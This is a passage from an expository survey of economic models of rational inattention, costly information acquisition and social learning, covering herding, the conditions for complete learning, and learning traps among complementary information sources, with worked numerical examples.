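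With a = b = 1, these are the agents with r = 16 and r = 1. The one who cared enough to read carefully relies on her neighbours half as much as the other. Under the DeGroot rule, effort makes no difference to the weights. The agents in this model are still not fully rational listeners, because they average their neighbours using fixed weights. If one neighbour has variance 0.25 and the other 1, an equal average has variance 0.3125. Weighting each neighbour by precision would reduce the variance to 0.2, and Lin and colleagues assume that agents know the variances they would need to do this.

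### What the experiments and the simulation test

Lin and colleagues recruited 137 people to estimate the percentage of red balls in images of red and blue ones. In the first experiment, they showed each image for 10, 20, 40, 60 or 90 seconds. They treated viewing time as the cost of attention and calculated the variance of the estimates at each time. The variance was lower when people had longer to look, and a power function fitted the relationship well. This is reasonable evidence for the shape of the cost function in this task, though Lin and colleagues assumed that a and b were the same for everyone.

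In the second experiment, people looked for as long as they wished and received a reward of 1, 2, 3 or 5 on finishing. Lin and colleagues divided them into a training group and a testing group. They used the training group to find a value of r for each reward, then used these values in the formula for v* to predict the variance of the testing group's estimates. The average prediction error was 6.63 per cent.

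That figure barely tests the formula, because once a and b are known, some value of r will reproduce any variance. If r is chosen to match the training group's variance at a given reward, the formula predicts that same variance. The small error therefore shows mainly that the two groups' estimates were about equally scattered. A better test would fix the link between r and the reward in advance. For example, if r were proportional to the reward and b were 1, the variance at a reward of 5 should be about 45 per cent of the variance at a reward of 1.

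As Lin and colleagues describe it, the payment is a reward for finishing, so it gives people no financial reason to be accurate, though they may work harder out of a sense of obligation. The variance of the estimates also measures only how far people differ from each other, so it would not reveal an error that everyone made, such as overestimating the share of red balls by ten percentage points.

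The simulation puts 100 agents in a network where a few have many links and the average is three. Over 10,000 runs with a true state of 0.6, beliefs gather around that value, and agents with smaller starting variances are less affected by their neighbours. But the starting variances are drawn at random between 0.009 and 0.18 instead of being set to v*. With a = b = 1, the most careful agents would need stakes 400 times as high as the least careful to produce a range that wide. The simulation cannot show whether agents would choose such different variances, or whether the careful agents would be the ones with many links.

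### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that every initial belief is centred on the truth. Taken literally, this means each agent's best estimate is already correct before she talks to anyone. The model makes more sense if the belief is read as a noisy signal whose errors average out to zero. Even then, agents can pay little attention, but they cannot pay attention to a biased source. Suppose that a careful reader with variance 0.25 uses a source that overstates θ by 1, while a casual reader with variance 1 uses an unbiased source. The careful reader's average squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the casual reader's is 1. Lin and colleagues motivate their model with the flood of information online, where biased sources are a serious possibility, but their agents can choose only how much to read.

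The general theory of rational inattention does not have this limitation. Its agents choose what to learn about as well as how much, and Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the theory works with incorrect priors. Incorrect priors can do more harm here than in other models, because people also use them to decide where to look. For example, a bank customer who worries about overdraft fees will pay closer attention to low balances than to high ones. If she wrongly believes that her account is never low, she may not check it at all.

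Agents in the model also choose their effort without considering what they will learn from later conversation. Suppose an agent knows that she will hear two independent signals of variance 1 before she has to act, and that she will weigh all her evidence by its precision. If she gathers precision p herself, her final precision will be p + 2. With a = b = 1, her total cost is r/(p + 2) + p, which is lowest when p + 2 equals the square root of r. An agent with r = 16 would gather a precision of 2 instead of 4, and one with r = 4 would gather nothing. Models in which agents anticipate each other's information can reach quite different conclusions about who learns.

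People may not be so calculating, however. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) had 600 people judge which of two colours was more common in a grid of 225 balls. Those who earned $1.25 for each right answer were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who earned $0.05 were right 63 per cent. A second group of 393 people did the same task, knowing that they would then see the guess of someone from the first group and knowing how much that person had earned per right answer. They spent significantly less time looking when they expected to hear from a badly paid peer than from a well-paid one, whereas standard models predict that they would look at least as carefully, because the badly paid peer's guess is less reliable. On average, the second group paid about as much attention as the better-paid people in the first group, who had nobody else's guess to rely on.

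The assumption that agents ignore the conversation may therefore describe many people fairly well, even though a rational agent would not ignore it. The same experiment gives less support to the assumption that agents know their neighbours' variances. Only 55 per cent of the second group thought that the better-paid people were more accurate, although Dasaratha and He had told them exactly what each group earned.

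Like the DeGroot rule, the updating rule wrongly treats every round of conversation as new evidence. Suppose three friends start with independent signals of variance 1, and each gives equal weight to the other two. After the first round, each friend correctly calculates a variance of 1/3, because three signals of precision 1 have a total precision of 3. Nobody learns anything new after that, but the rule gives a variance of 1/9 in the second round and 1/27 in the third. The friends' estimates are no more accurate than the original signals allow, and the random draws that agents publish only add noise. DeGroot agents do not report how sure they are, but these agents become more certain each round. If all three friends had read the same slanted source, they would become almost certain of the wrong answer.

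The ball task cannot test any of this, because participants look at one accurate picture and have no sources to choose from. They also never exchange estimates, so the experiments do not test the model's second stage. We need evidence from search engines and feeds to tell whether people's online reading resembles counting balls.

### Recovering attention costs from choices

A critic could argue that the model adds more unknowns than it removes. A network model with fixed accuracies needs one starting variance per agent. Lin and colleagues replace it with three numbers, a, b and r, which cannot be recovered from the variance. If b = 1, an agent with a = 1 and r = 4 chooses a variance of 0.5, and so does one with a = 4 and r = 16. In *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017) describe the general difficulty of directly observing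 costs that consist of time, effort and cognitive resources. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) points out that an agent's best signal also depends on the choice of cost function.

The objection is strongest when a modeller can choose any cost function. It is weaker for the entropy cost, which has only one unknown, λ. A student's accuracy at one reward fixes λ and therefore her predicted accuracy at every other reward, which is why Dean and Neligh could reject the entropy cost. Sims (2005) also argued in *Rational Inattention* that the theory improves on just assuming that people observe things with error, because it derives the form of the error from the decision they face.

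Economists can also measure the costs of attention by treating a person like a firm, as in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018). A firm increases output until the cost of one more unit equals the price, so its output at different prices reveals its costs. Similarly, how accurate a person is at different rewards reveals the cost of being accurate.

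Lin and colleagues' formula illustrates this. Suppose an experimenter can set r, and finds that a person chooses a variance of 1 when r = 1, 0.5 when r = 4 and 0.25 when r = 16. If values in between follow the same pattern, r = 1/v². At each point, r equals the extra effort per unit of a small reduction in variance, so the area under this curve between 0.25 and 1 is the total extra effort. That area is 3, the difference between the effort costs of 4 and 1 that the experimenter could not see. In their experiment, Caplin and colleagues found that the costs they recovered were closely related to how long people took to decide. They suggest that breaking costs down into inputs such as time might make estimates from one task useful for another.

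de Oliveira and colleagues use choices that people make before they learn anything. In the entropy example, an agent with λ = 1 expects to gain 0.620 from the buying decision after paying for attention, so she would exchange it for a certain payment of that amount. An agent with λ = 0.5 would want at least 0.717. What people would give up for a set of options therefore reveals what attention costs them, and under standard conditions, enough such choices identify the whole cost function.

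Both methods assume that people know their own attention costs and respond to them correctly. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked people how much they would pay to make an attention task easier. People would pay more when accuracy earned a higher reward, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their costs correctly. Practice and feedback did not necessarily remove the error. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, studied millions of online chess moves, where time spent on one move leaves less for later ones. Strong players divided their time well between moves, but weak players spent too long on individual moves. If weaker players do not allocate their attention well, their choices are a poor guide to its cost.

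*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang, 2026) estimates information costs from ordinary behaviour, without an experimenter who knows the right answer. The method needs one observable feature that changes what an option is worth and another that changes only how hard it is to evaluate. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay, these are the wage and the task description. The estimated costs are close to zero when a description states both what workers must do and how much of it there is. At the estimated costs, workers take a task 2.62 per cent of the time on average. The model predicts that this would rise to 8.90 per cent if the costs were halved and 12.87 per cent if workers were fully informed. These predictions rely on the entropy cost, which did badly in the ball experiments, and on the assumption that workers know how their own suitability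 varies across tasks.

Each of these methods treats a person as deciding alone. If she has already learned from others, the estimates can be wrong in the same way as the search cost estimates that Lomys and Tarantino studied.

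## Buying information when others can be copied

Banerjee expected herding to get worse if signals had a price, and a price of 0.05 had that effect in the buying example. The first agent bought a signal and everyone after her copied her, so the crowd was wrong with probability 0.30, compared with 0.155 when signals were free. The same thing happens at any positive price below 0.2, which is the signal's value to the first agent when a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

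### One person does the research

A tiny price can nearly double the crowd's error rate, but this result depends on a rule that nobody can buy more than one signal. If agents can instead buy as many as they like, one at a time, the first agent keeps buying until one answer leads the other by so many signals that another signal is not worth its price.

The second agent can infer from the first agent's choice which answer she thought more likely, and because he knows the price of a signal, he can work out how confident she was. He therefore starts with the belief at which she stopped buying signals. Another signal wasn't worth the price to her, so it isn't worth the price to him either. At every price below 0.2, the first agent does all the research and everyone else copies her.

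| Price per signal | Lead at which the first agent stops | Signals she buys on average | Chance that the crowd is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.845 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 6.4 | 0.927 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 9.3 | 0.967 |

At a price of 0.05, the crowd does as well as in the cascade with free signals, and at lower prices it does better, because in that cascade each agent gets only one signal. Whether free-riding leaves a crowd worse informed than in the classic models therefore depends on how much the one person who investigates can find out. But the crowd can't reach certainty at any positive price, since the first agent always stops before she is certain and nobody after her buys more signals.

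### Strong signals and fine choices

Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, concludes that wrong herds are not robust, because with free signals they occur only if the list of actions is short and the signals are bounded. This conclusion changes when signals have a price, whichever of the two assumptions is dropped.

The first case is unbounded signals, as in the example where s has density 2s if the product is good and 2 − 2s if it is bad. At a public belief μ above ½, an agent changes her decision only if s is below 1 − μ. The signal is worth (1 − μ)² to her, which is the expected reduction in her mistakes. That is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5, 0.01 at 0.9 and 0.0001 at 0.99. If a signal costs every agent 0.01, nobody buys one once the public belief reaches 0.9, which can happen after only four purchases of the product in a row. Signals strong enough to break the herd are still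 possible, but they are too rare for anyone to pay to look for one.

If the cost of a signal differs between people and is close to zero for some, learning continues, but slowly. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. At a public belief of 0.99, only one agent in 2,500 has a cost low enough to buy the signal. If the product is bad, about 2 per cent of those who buy the signal decline the product, so about one agent in 126,000 declines it, compared with one in 50 when signals are free.

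Finer choices help for a different reason. Suppose agents report a probability that the product is good and lose the square of their error, so each agent's best report is her belief. Anyone who sees the report can then work out her signal. Finer choices also give agents more reason to buy information. At a public belief of 0.845, one more signal of accuracy 0.7 cannot change a decision to buy the product, so it is worth nothing to an agent who only chooses whether to buy. It would change a reported probability, though, and lower the expected loss by about 0.012, so an agent will pay for the signal if it costs less than that. The benefit shrinks as the public belief nears certainty, so a fixed price eventually stops this kind of learning too.

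### When learning is complete

Ali proves a general version of these results. His players, who differ in how costly they find each test, pay for one only if its result might change what they do. The theorem uses three definitions:

- A test is affordable if, for every budget above zero, some fraction of players can run it within that budget. A test that costs everyone 0.05 is not affordable, but one whose cost varies evenly between 0 and 0.25 is.
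- Overturning information is affordable if, for every level of confidence short of certainty, some affordable test can produce a result strong enough to outweigh it.
- A decision is responsive if any change in a player's belief changes her best action. Reporting a probability is responsive. Choosing whether to buy is not, because buying is the best choice at every belief above 0.5.

Ali calls a decision "unresponsive at certainty" if the best action for someone who is certain is also best for someone who is nearly certain. Every decision with a finite list of actions is of this type. The table shows when learning is complete.

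| Decision | Every test costs everyone at least some minimum | Some tests are affordable, but none can overturn strong beliefs | Overturning information is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| Unresponsive at certainty | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |

The proof uses the fact that the public belief must converge, since its expected change at each step is zero and it stays between 0 and 1. It can settle short of certainty only if nobody at that belief buys information that might change her action. If some players did, their choices would keep moving the public belief.

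Suppose the public belief in the buying example is 0.96. Even a perfect test would prevent a mistake only 4 per cent of the time, so it is worth at most 0.04. If every test costs everyone at least 0.05, nobody buys one, and learning stops. This also holds for responsive decisions. If no test can overturn a strong belief, a person choosing whether to buy the product has no use for tests once the public belief is strong enough, even if they cost her almost nothing. Someone reporting a probability would still use affordable ones.

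Complete learning doesn't require a single test that can overturn every belief. In one of Ali's examples, it occurs with a series of tests, each cheaper than the last. Each test nearly always gives a weak result but has a small chance of a strong one, and the strongest possible result gets stronger along the series.

A decision with a continuous range of actions can still be unresponsive, meaning that some changes in belief do not change the best action. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility can put any share of her wealth into an asset that doubles the stake if it is good and loses it otherwise. If she believes with probability μ that the asset is good, her best share is 2μ − 1 when μ is above ½ and zero otherwise. She invests nothing whether her belief is 0.1 or 0.4, so a crowd can wrongly settle on not investing in a good asset.

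A market price can make a simple choice responsive. In Ali's financial model, traders choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing, and a dealer adjusts the price to match the public belief. Any news then gives a trader a reason to buy or sell, however confident the market is. As a result, the price converges to the asset's true value if and only if some test is affordable. For example, if the asset is worth either 0 or 1 and every test costs at least 0.05, no trader investigates once the price is above about 0.974, so the price can stay there even if the asset is worth 0. The gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices vanishes whether or not information is affordable, so a narrow gap is not evidence that the price is right.

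Differences in prior beliefs can also keep learning going. Ali's main theorem assumes a common prior, but the 2016 version of the paper also considers players with different priors. If priors range from 0 to 1, learning is complete even when the affordable tests are weak, because someone is always undecided. In the buying example, a person with a prior of 0.3 who sees the first agent buy moves to a belief of 0.5 and would pay up to 0.2 for a signal. If no prior lies close to 0 or 1, eventually nobody is undecided and learning stops.

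### When everyone can see the evidence

Letting agents see earlier agents' evidence guarantees complete learning when signals are free, but it usually makes no difference when agents must buy signals, because confident agents stop gathering evidence either way.

*Value of Information in Social Learning* notes that if agents could see earlier agents' free signals, a more informative source would never make anyone worse off. If the signals are visible but must be bought, a better source can help the first agent and harm everyone after her, because she buys fewer signals. Suppose that agents can buy as many signals as they like for 0.05 each. If signals are right with probability 0.9, the first agent buys until one answer leads by two, and the crowd is right with probability 0.988. If signals are right with probability 0.95, she stops after one, because a second is not worth 0.05, and the crowd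 is right with probability 0.95.

The failure can occur even without free-riding. Ali compares his players with a planner who makes every choice, sees all the evidence and cares about the future, though less than the present. If every test costs at least some minimum amount, the planner also stops short of certainty, because the total gain from being slightly more accurate no longer covers the cost. The planner does better than the players when weak tests are free and the decision is unresponsive at certainty. A player won't run a test that cannot change her own choice, but the planner will, because many weak results together can change later choices.

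### Searching for the better product

In Ali's model, a strong public belief can make a weak signal useless. Mueller-Frank and Pai instead assume that examining an option reveals exactly how good it is, so the information could always change the decision. Their agents can choose only an option they have examined. The first examination is free, and each further one has a cost that varies across people and is known only to the person examining.

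Suppose there are two phones, A and B, and the quality of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first agent examines A and finds that its quality is 0.6. B is better with probability 0.4, and if so, it is better by 0.2 on average. Examining B is therefore worth 0.08 to her, and she does it if her search cost is lower than that.

If she chooses A, the second agent examines A and learns that its quality is 0.6. He doesn't know whether she looked at B, but if she did, she must have found it worse. So the value to him of looking at B is 0.08 times the probability that she didn't. For later agents, it is 0.08 times the probability that nobody has looked at B yet, which falls as more people choose A. If anyone chooses B, that agent must have examined both and found B better, so no later agent chooses A.

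Suppose that costs are spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.24. Once the probability that nobody has looked at B falls to 0.5, looking is worth only 0.04, the lowest possible cost, so nobody looks. With these costs, that probability gets ever closer to 0.5. In the long run nobody checks, even though B is still better with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If costs can instead be arbitrarily close to zero, someone will eventually be willing to look, however small the chance that it is worthwhile.

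Mueller-Frank and Pai prove that, apart from trivial cases, late agents almost surely choose the best option if and only if search costs can be arbitrarily close to zero. This holds however rare low costs are, which is surprising because people with low costs can free-ride too. With two options, they show that the probability of a wrong choice falls in inverse proportion to the agent's place in line.

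The theorem is less fragile than its sharp line between zero and positive costs suggests. In the phone example, a small minimum cost does only a little harm. If the lowest cost is 0.001 instead of 0.04, people stop looking when the probability that nobody has looked is about 0.0125, and B is then better with probability 0.005. In the cascade with one signal each, even the smallest price raises the crowd's error from 0.155 to 0.30. The difference comes from the assumption that looking at a phone reveals its exact quality. If looking gave only a noisy impression, Ali's conditions would apply.

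### Buying accuracy in small amounts

A person who reads for another minute learns a little more, so the cost of information often rises gradually. *Social learning and costly information acquisition* (Burguet and Vives, 2000) studies this case. Agents in the model predict an unknown number, choose how much effort to put into gathering their own information, and see only a noisy average of past predictions. The result depends on the marginal cost of information (the cost of a tiny bit more) for someone who has not yet gathered any. If it is positive, public information never grows beyond a certain limit. If it is zero, public information grows without limit, but more slowly than when agents receive signals for free.

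A simpler version, in which agents see all earlier signals, shows why. Let P be the precision of everything earlier agents have learned, including the prior. An agent who adds precision x has an expected squared error of 1/(P + x). If precision costs c per unit, she chooses x to minimise

1/(P + x) + cx

Suppose an agent already has precision P and buys x more units at a cost of c each. Her average squared error is 1/(P + x), so a little more precision reduces it by 1/(P + x)² per unit, and she buys until P + x = 1/√c. With c = 0.01, she stops at a total precision of 10. If the prior precision is 1, the first agent buys 9 units. Everyone after her can copy her belief, so they already have a precision of 10 and buy nothing. The average squared error stays at 0.1 however many people follow.

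If the cost is instead kx², the first tiny amount is almost free. The agent buys until 1/(P + x)² = 2kx, which always has a solution with x above zero, so everyone buys something. When P is large, x is roughly 1/(2kP²), and each agent raises P³ by about 3P²x, or 3/(2k). After n agents, P is therefore about the cube root of 3n/(2k). With k = 0.01, the tenth agent reaches a precision of about 10.9, the thousandth about 53 and the millionth about 531. Doubling the precision takes eight times as many agents, compared with twice as many if each agent received a free signal of precision 1.

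Burguet and Vives find that agents gather too little information, and the linear example shows how much this can raise the group's loss. Suppose that 100 people make predictions, with c = 0.01 and a prior precision of 1. If the first agent buys 9 units, the group's total loss is 100 × 0.1 + 0.09 = 10.09. If she bought 99 units, the total would be 100 × 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.99. But her own loss would rise from 0.19 to 1.00, so she has no reason to buy that much.

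They also find that more public information can do harm, and the buying example can show the same effect. Suppose signals that are right with probability 0.7 cost 0.02 each, and a free public test that is right with probability 0.9 arrives before anyone acts. Then nobody buys a signal, and everyone is right with probability 0.9. Without the test, the first agent would buy signals, and everyone after her would be right with probability 0.927.

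Burguet and Vives seem to contradict Ali, who finds that learning is complete for responsive decisions if some test is affordable. Predicting a number is responsive, and with a linear cost anyone can buy a little precision for almost nothing. But the two models differ in what agents can buy. In Ali's model, informative tests cannot be arbitrarily weak, so if players keep running tests forever, they learn the truth. In Burguet and Vives's model, as Bobkova and Mass (2023) point out in *Two-Dimensional Information Acquisition in Social Learning*, agents can keep buying smaller and smaller amounts of precision whose total stays limited. Everyone in that model also faces the same costs, so any fixed amount of precision costs every agent the same positive sum and is not affordable in Ali's sense.

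### A taste for the unpopular

So far, agents have cared only about being right, but some people also want to be different. An analyst may get more attention for an unusual recommendation, and a diner may prefer an empty restaurant. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) adds this preference to the buying example. An agent earns 1 for a right choice and loses k times the popularity of her action, which is the share of earlier agents who chose it. Popularity starts at ½ for both actions.

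Suppose k = 1 and each agent can buy one signal of accuracy 0.7 for 0.05. The first agent buys a signal, finds that it is good and buys the product, which raises the public belief to 0.7. For the second agent, the popularity of buying is 1, so buying is worth 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and declining is worth 0.3. He declines without buying a signal. Later agents know this, so the public belief stays at 0.7. The third agent sees one purchase and one refusal. Buying is worth 0.2 to her and declining −0.2. Even a bad signal would only make the two equal, so she buys the product without getting a signal.

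For the fourth agent, the popularity of buying is two-thirds. Buying is worth 0.033 and declining −0.033, so he is almost indifferent, and a signal would now determine his choice. A good signal raises the value of buying to 0.178, and a bad one raises the value of declining to 0.167. On average, the signal is worth 0.14, well above its price, so research restarts even though nobody has learned anything since the first agent.

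Ivanik and Lukyanov's formulas imply that agents in this example buy 9.3 signals on average before research stops for good. The public belief then points the wrong way with probability 0.033, compared with 0.30 when k = 0. Accurate beliefs do not guarantee accurate choices, because some agents knowingly pick the less popular action. In the long run, 94 per cent of choices are right on average when k = 1, 72 per cent when k = 2 and 61 per cent when k = 4, although the beliefs are equally accurate in all three cases. A strong enough preference for the less popular action therefore leads to worse choices than plain copying, which is right 70 per cent of the time.

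When agents can choose the precision of a normally distributed signal, a linear cost no longer prevents complete learning. Ivanik and Lukyanov show that if the cost is proportional to precision raised to a power β, learning is complete exactly when k is at least 1 and β is greater than ½. A linear cost (β = 1) satisfies the condition on β even though its marginal cost at zero is positive.

This does not contradict Burguet and Vives, because weak information is worth more to an agent who is indifferent between two actions than to one who is predicting a number. A signal of low precision x typically moves an agent's belief by an amount proportional to √x. If she is indifferent, any movement determines which action she chooses, and her gain is proportional to the movement. An agent minimising squared error instead gains in proportion to the square of the movement, and therefore to x.

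At a cost of 0.01 per unit of precision, a signal of precision 0.01 costs 0.0001. An indifferent agent with a public belief of 0.99 gains about 0.0008 from this signal. An agent who predicts a number and already has a precision of 10 gains just under 0.0001, so she doesn't buy it. A weaker signal isn't worth buying for her either, because the gain and the cost shrink in nearly the same proportion. For the indifferent agent, cutting the precision to a quarter halves the gain but quarters the cost, so a weak enough signal is always worth buying.

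A choice between two actions would not be enough to sustain learning if agents had no taste for the unpopular one. When agents care only about being right, someone with a belief of 0.99 is far from indifferent, and a weak signal almost never changes her decision. Popularity can make an agent indifferent at any public belief if k is at least 1, but if k is less than 1 it cannot do so near certainty, and learning stops.

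Complete learning also requires popularity to change gradually. Ivanik and Lukyanov consider a case with k = 1 and a cost equal to precision, in which the latest action makes up four-fifths of the popularity measure. The first agent buys a weak signal, which moves the public belief only to about 0.52 or 0.48, but her action moves popularity from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1. The next agent is then so far from indifferent that no signal is worth its cost to him. He chooses the unpopular action, which makes the other one unpopular for the next agent. Actions alternate forever, nobody buys information again, and half of all choices are wrong.

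## Choosing among many sources

In the models so far, agents have one question and choose how much to learn about it. Someone with an hour to read must also choose which question to read about, and time spent on one question is unavailable for others. This trade-off can stop social learning even when every source is free. When many sources cover the same question, a crowd can also settle on a poor source and keep using it, even though all the evidence is public.

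### A shared question and a personal one

How much health insurance a person should buy depends on facts that are the same for everyone, such as how reliably an insurer pays, and on that person's own risk of illness. In Bobkova and Mass's model, each agent in turn predicts a weighted sum of a common unknown and a personal one. She sees all earlier predictions and has a free but fixed budget for learning, which she divides between the two unknowns.

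Let P be the precision of what the public record reveals about the common question, Q the precision she starts with on her personal question, and μ the weight of the personal part. If she adds precision ρ on the common question, the rest of her budget adds precision f(ρ) on the personal one. Her expected squared error is

(1 − μ)²/(P + ρ) + μ²/(Q + f(ρ))

Extra precision is worth less to someone who already knows a lot, so her choice depends on P. If P is low enough, she spends the whole budget on the common question. If P is high enough, she spends it all on her personal question. In between, she splits it. Every agent who learns about the common question raises P for later agents, who then give that question less of their attention.

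Suppose Q = 1, μ = 0.6, and the agent can trade precision on one question for an equal amount on the other, so f(ρ) = 1 − ρ. Her best choice is then ρ = 0.8 − 0.6P. If the public precision P starts at 1, the first agent devotes 0.2 of her budget to the common question. If later agents can see her signals, the second starts from 1.2 and adds 0.08, and the third starts from 1.28 and adds 0.032. The public precision approaches 4/3, where the best choice of ρ is zero, and never exceeds it.

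A free public report may not help. If it raised P from 1 to 1.3 before anyone acted, agents would learn less themselves and P would still end up at 4/3. Only a report that raised P above 4/3 would make a lasting difference, and then nobody would study the common question.

When P has reached 4/3, each agent's expected error is 0.30, compared with 0.18 if the crowd knew the common answer exactly. An agent who then spent her whole budget on the common question would raise her own error to 0.43 but lower everyone else's to 0.25. Three later agents would together gain more than she lost, but she has no reason to accept that loss.

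In the full model, agents see only predictions. A high prediction can reflect good news about either the common or the personal part, so agents learn little about either from it. The first agent learns 0.2 units about the common question, but her prediction adds only 0.024 to the public precision. Learning is therefore slower, but it still ends at 4/3.

Bobkova and Mass prove that learning about the common question is complete if and only if agents can learn the first tiny bit about it without giving up any personal knowledge. If they must give up any fixed amount, that loss eventually exceeds the shrinking benefit of the first bit. The same happens in the model of Burguet and Vives, where the fixed cost is money instead of knowledge.

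The condition holds if, for example, f(ρ) = 1 − ρ². An agent who adds 0.01 on the common question then gives up only 0.0001 on her own, so everyone contributes something, but the contributions become very small. By the model's formulas, the public precision after a million agents reaches about 139 if signals are visible, but about 9 if agents see only predictions.

The condition fails if every hour of study yields the same precision, as in the linear case, or if concentrating on one question is easier than dividing attention between two. It holds only if a person learns almost nothing from the last moments she spends on her own question. Bobkova and Mass doubt that this is true of health insurance or financial markets. Their result also applies when the two questions are unrelated and a person makes a separate prediction about each, so people can neglect a question that matters to everyone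 because they have something else to look into.

### The order in which people learn

People who care mostly about the common question can sustain learning for longer. In the linear case, an agent with μ = 0.6 stops studying the common question when P reaches 4/3, one with μ = 0.2 stops at 8, and one with μ = 0.02 stops at 98. Learning is complete if people who care less and less about their personal question keep arriving.

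If there is only one such person, the final P depends on when she moves. Suppose signals are visible, one agent has μ = 0.2 and all the others have μ = 0.6. At any P up to 3, she spends her whole budget on the common question. If she goes first, she raises P from 1 to 2, and nobody after her adds anything. If she goes second, the agent before her adds 0.2, and P ends at 2.2. The later she moves, the closer the final P is to 7/3.

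Whether such people should always wait until everyone else has contributed depends on the terms on which agents can trade one kind of knowledge for the other. Suppose that agents can gain half a unit of common knowledge without giving up any personal knowledge, but must give up one unit of personal knowledge for each further unit. An agent with μ = 0.6 takes only the half unit, whether she moves first or second. An agent with μ = 0.4 learns 0.8 units of common knowledge if he goes first and 0.6 if he goes after her. The public precision after both have moved is therefore 2.3 if he goes first and 2.1 if he goes second.

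### Learning traps

Bobkova and Mass's agents choose a question and receive unbiased evidence about it. In practice, people choose between sources, and many sources are biased. A wide choice is useful even to someone who consults only one source, because she can pick the one that suits her decision. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) analyses this benefit. But Liang and Mu (2020) show in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps* that a wide choice can also harm a crowd when the best sources are useful only in combination.

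Agents in their model move one after another. Each picks one source, sees a noisy reading from it and predicts an unknown number, such as the quality of a phone. All readings are public, so nobody has to guess what earlier agents knew. Suppose there are three sources, each with an independent error of variance 1:

- An expert's score equals three times the phone's quality, plus the expert's bias, plus the error. The bias is always the same, but nobody knows how large it is.
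- A check on the expert equals her bias plus the error.
- A plain rating equals the phone's quality plus the error.

Let v be the variance of people's beliefs about the expert's bias. Dividing the expert's score by three gives an estimate of quality with an error variance of (v + 1)/9, so its precision is 9/(v + 1). The plain rating has a precision of 1, so it is the better source when v is above 8. The check alone gives no information about the phone, so in that case the first agent picks the plain rating. Her reading reveals nothing about the expert's bias, so every later agent faces the same choice and also picks the plain rating.

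The crowd could learn much faster by combining the expert's score with the check. Subtracting the check from the score cancels the bias and leaves three times the quality plus an error of variance 2. Together, the two readings have a precision of 9/2, or 2.25 per reading, compared with 1 for the plain rating. Liang and Mu call this situation a learning trap.

One agent could end the trap for everyone after her by using the check. If v is 15, the check lowers it to 15/16, and the expert's score is then worth 4.6 units of precision to the next agent. Whenever v is below 8, all later agents use only the score and the check. But she would learn nothing about the phone from the check, so she has no reason to use it. The trap depends only on what the sources measure and how uncertain people are at the outset. The readings have no effect on which source anyone picks, so unlucky early signals cannot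 cause the trap, as they can a wrong cascade.

Having more sources can therefore make a crowd learn more slowly. Without the plain rating, agents would have to use the expert's score and the check, and would always end up learning at the faster rate. Making the plain rating worse, by giving it the same bias as the expert's score, would also remove the trap, because nobody could then learn the phone's quality without learning about the bias.

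### When a crowd gets stuck

To find out when traps are possible, Liang and Mu look at groups of sources. They call a group complementary if using all its members repeatedly would eventually reveal the answer, but using only some of them would not. In the phone example, the plain rating is a complementary group by itself, and the expert's score and the check together form another.

Liang and Mu then count the unknowns: the quantity that people care about and all the biases. If every complementary group has as many sources as there are unknowns, the crowd eventually uses the best group, whatever prior the crowd starts with. If a complementary group has fewer, then under a mild condition on the sources, some priors lead the crowd to end up using only that group. This is a trap unless the group is the best one. The phone example has two unknowns, quality and bias, but the plain rating is a complementary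 group by itself, so a trap is possible.

The number of sources people need matters because it affects which biases they learn about. If they need as many sources as there are unknowns, they cannot learn the answer without also learning every bias. They can then compare all the sources accurately and move to the best ones. If a smaller group is enough, they may never learn about some biases and so continue to undervalue the sources that have them.

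Whether or not the sources meet the mild condition, a crowd can settle on a complementary group if and only if replacing any one member with an outside source would make learning slower. In the phone example, replacing the plain rating with either the score or the check would leave the crowd unable to learn the quality, because the score and the check reveal it only together and each agent chooses only one source.

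*All Substitution Is Local* (2026) attributes such traps to beliefs at which one source alone cannot change a decision. In the buying example, an agent who has seen two purchases gains nothing from one more signal, although three bad signals together would change her mind.

*Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu 2018), an earlier version of the work, applies the idea to economists who run trials of microcredit (small loans to poor people). Each trial takes place at a single site, so its result reflects local conditions as well as the general effect. The example has four unknowns: the effect of microcredit and separate biases for India, Morocco and urban areas. Three Indian sites are enough to work out the effect, as are three Moroccan ones. With the example's numbers, Liang and Mu's formula implies that the Moroccan sites add 16 times as much precision per trial as the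 Indian ones.

But starting from some priors, economists end up running trials only in India. They learn more about the Indian bias from each trial, which makes the next Indian trial easier to interpret, but they learn nothing about the Moroccan bias. Each economist wants her own trial to add as much as possible to current knowledge, so she runs it in India too.

### What a trap costs, and how to escape

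People in a trap still learn the truth, but more slowly, so the harm depends on whether the truth changes. If it is fixed, the average loss approaches zero over a very long period. If it drifts, old readings go out of date and people never fully make up for the slower learning. Liang and Mu show that when the drift is very slow, the long-run squared error can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of at least the square root of the ratio of learning speeds. This is 1.5 in the phone example and 4 in the microcredit example. A trap can slow learning by any amount, but a more severe trap requires people to start out more uncertain about the bias.

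Liang and Mu study three remedies. The obvious one, making every source more accurate, is not reliable. Suppose v is 15 and each agent gets 100 readings from the source she picks instead of one. The plain rating then has a precision of 100, but the expert's score still has a precision below 0.6, because repeated readings do not remove its bias. In general, any trap possible with single readings remains possible with more accurate ones, although a crowd with a particular prior may escape.

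Letting each agent take several readings from different sources works better. An agent with v = 15 who takes two readings gets a precision of 4.6 from the score and the check, but 2 from two plain ratings, so she chooses the efficient pair out of self-interest. Efficient learning is guaranteed if each agent takes enough readings, but how many she needs depends on the sources. Liang and Mu compare this remedy to judging researchers on several papers at once.

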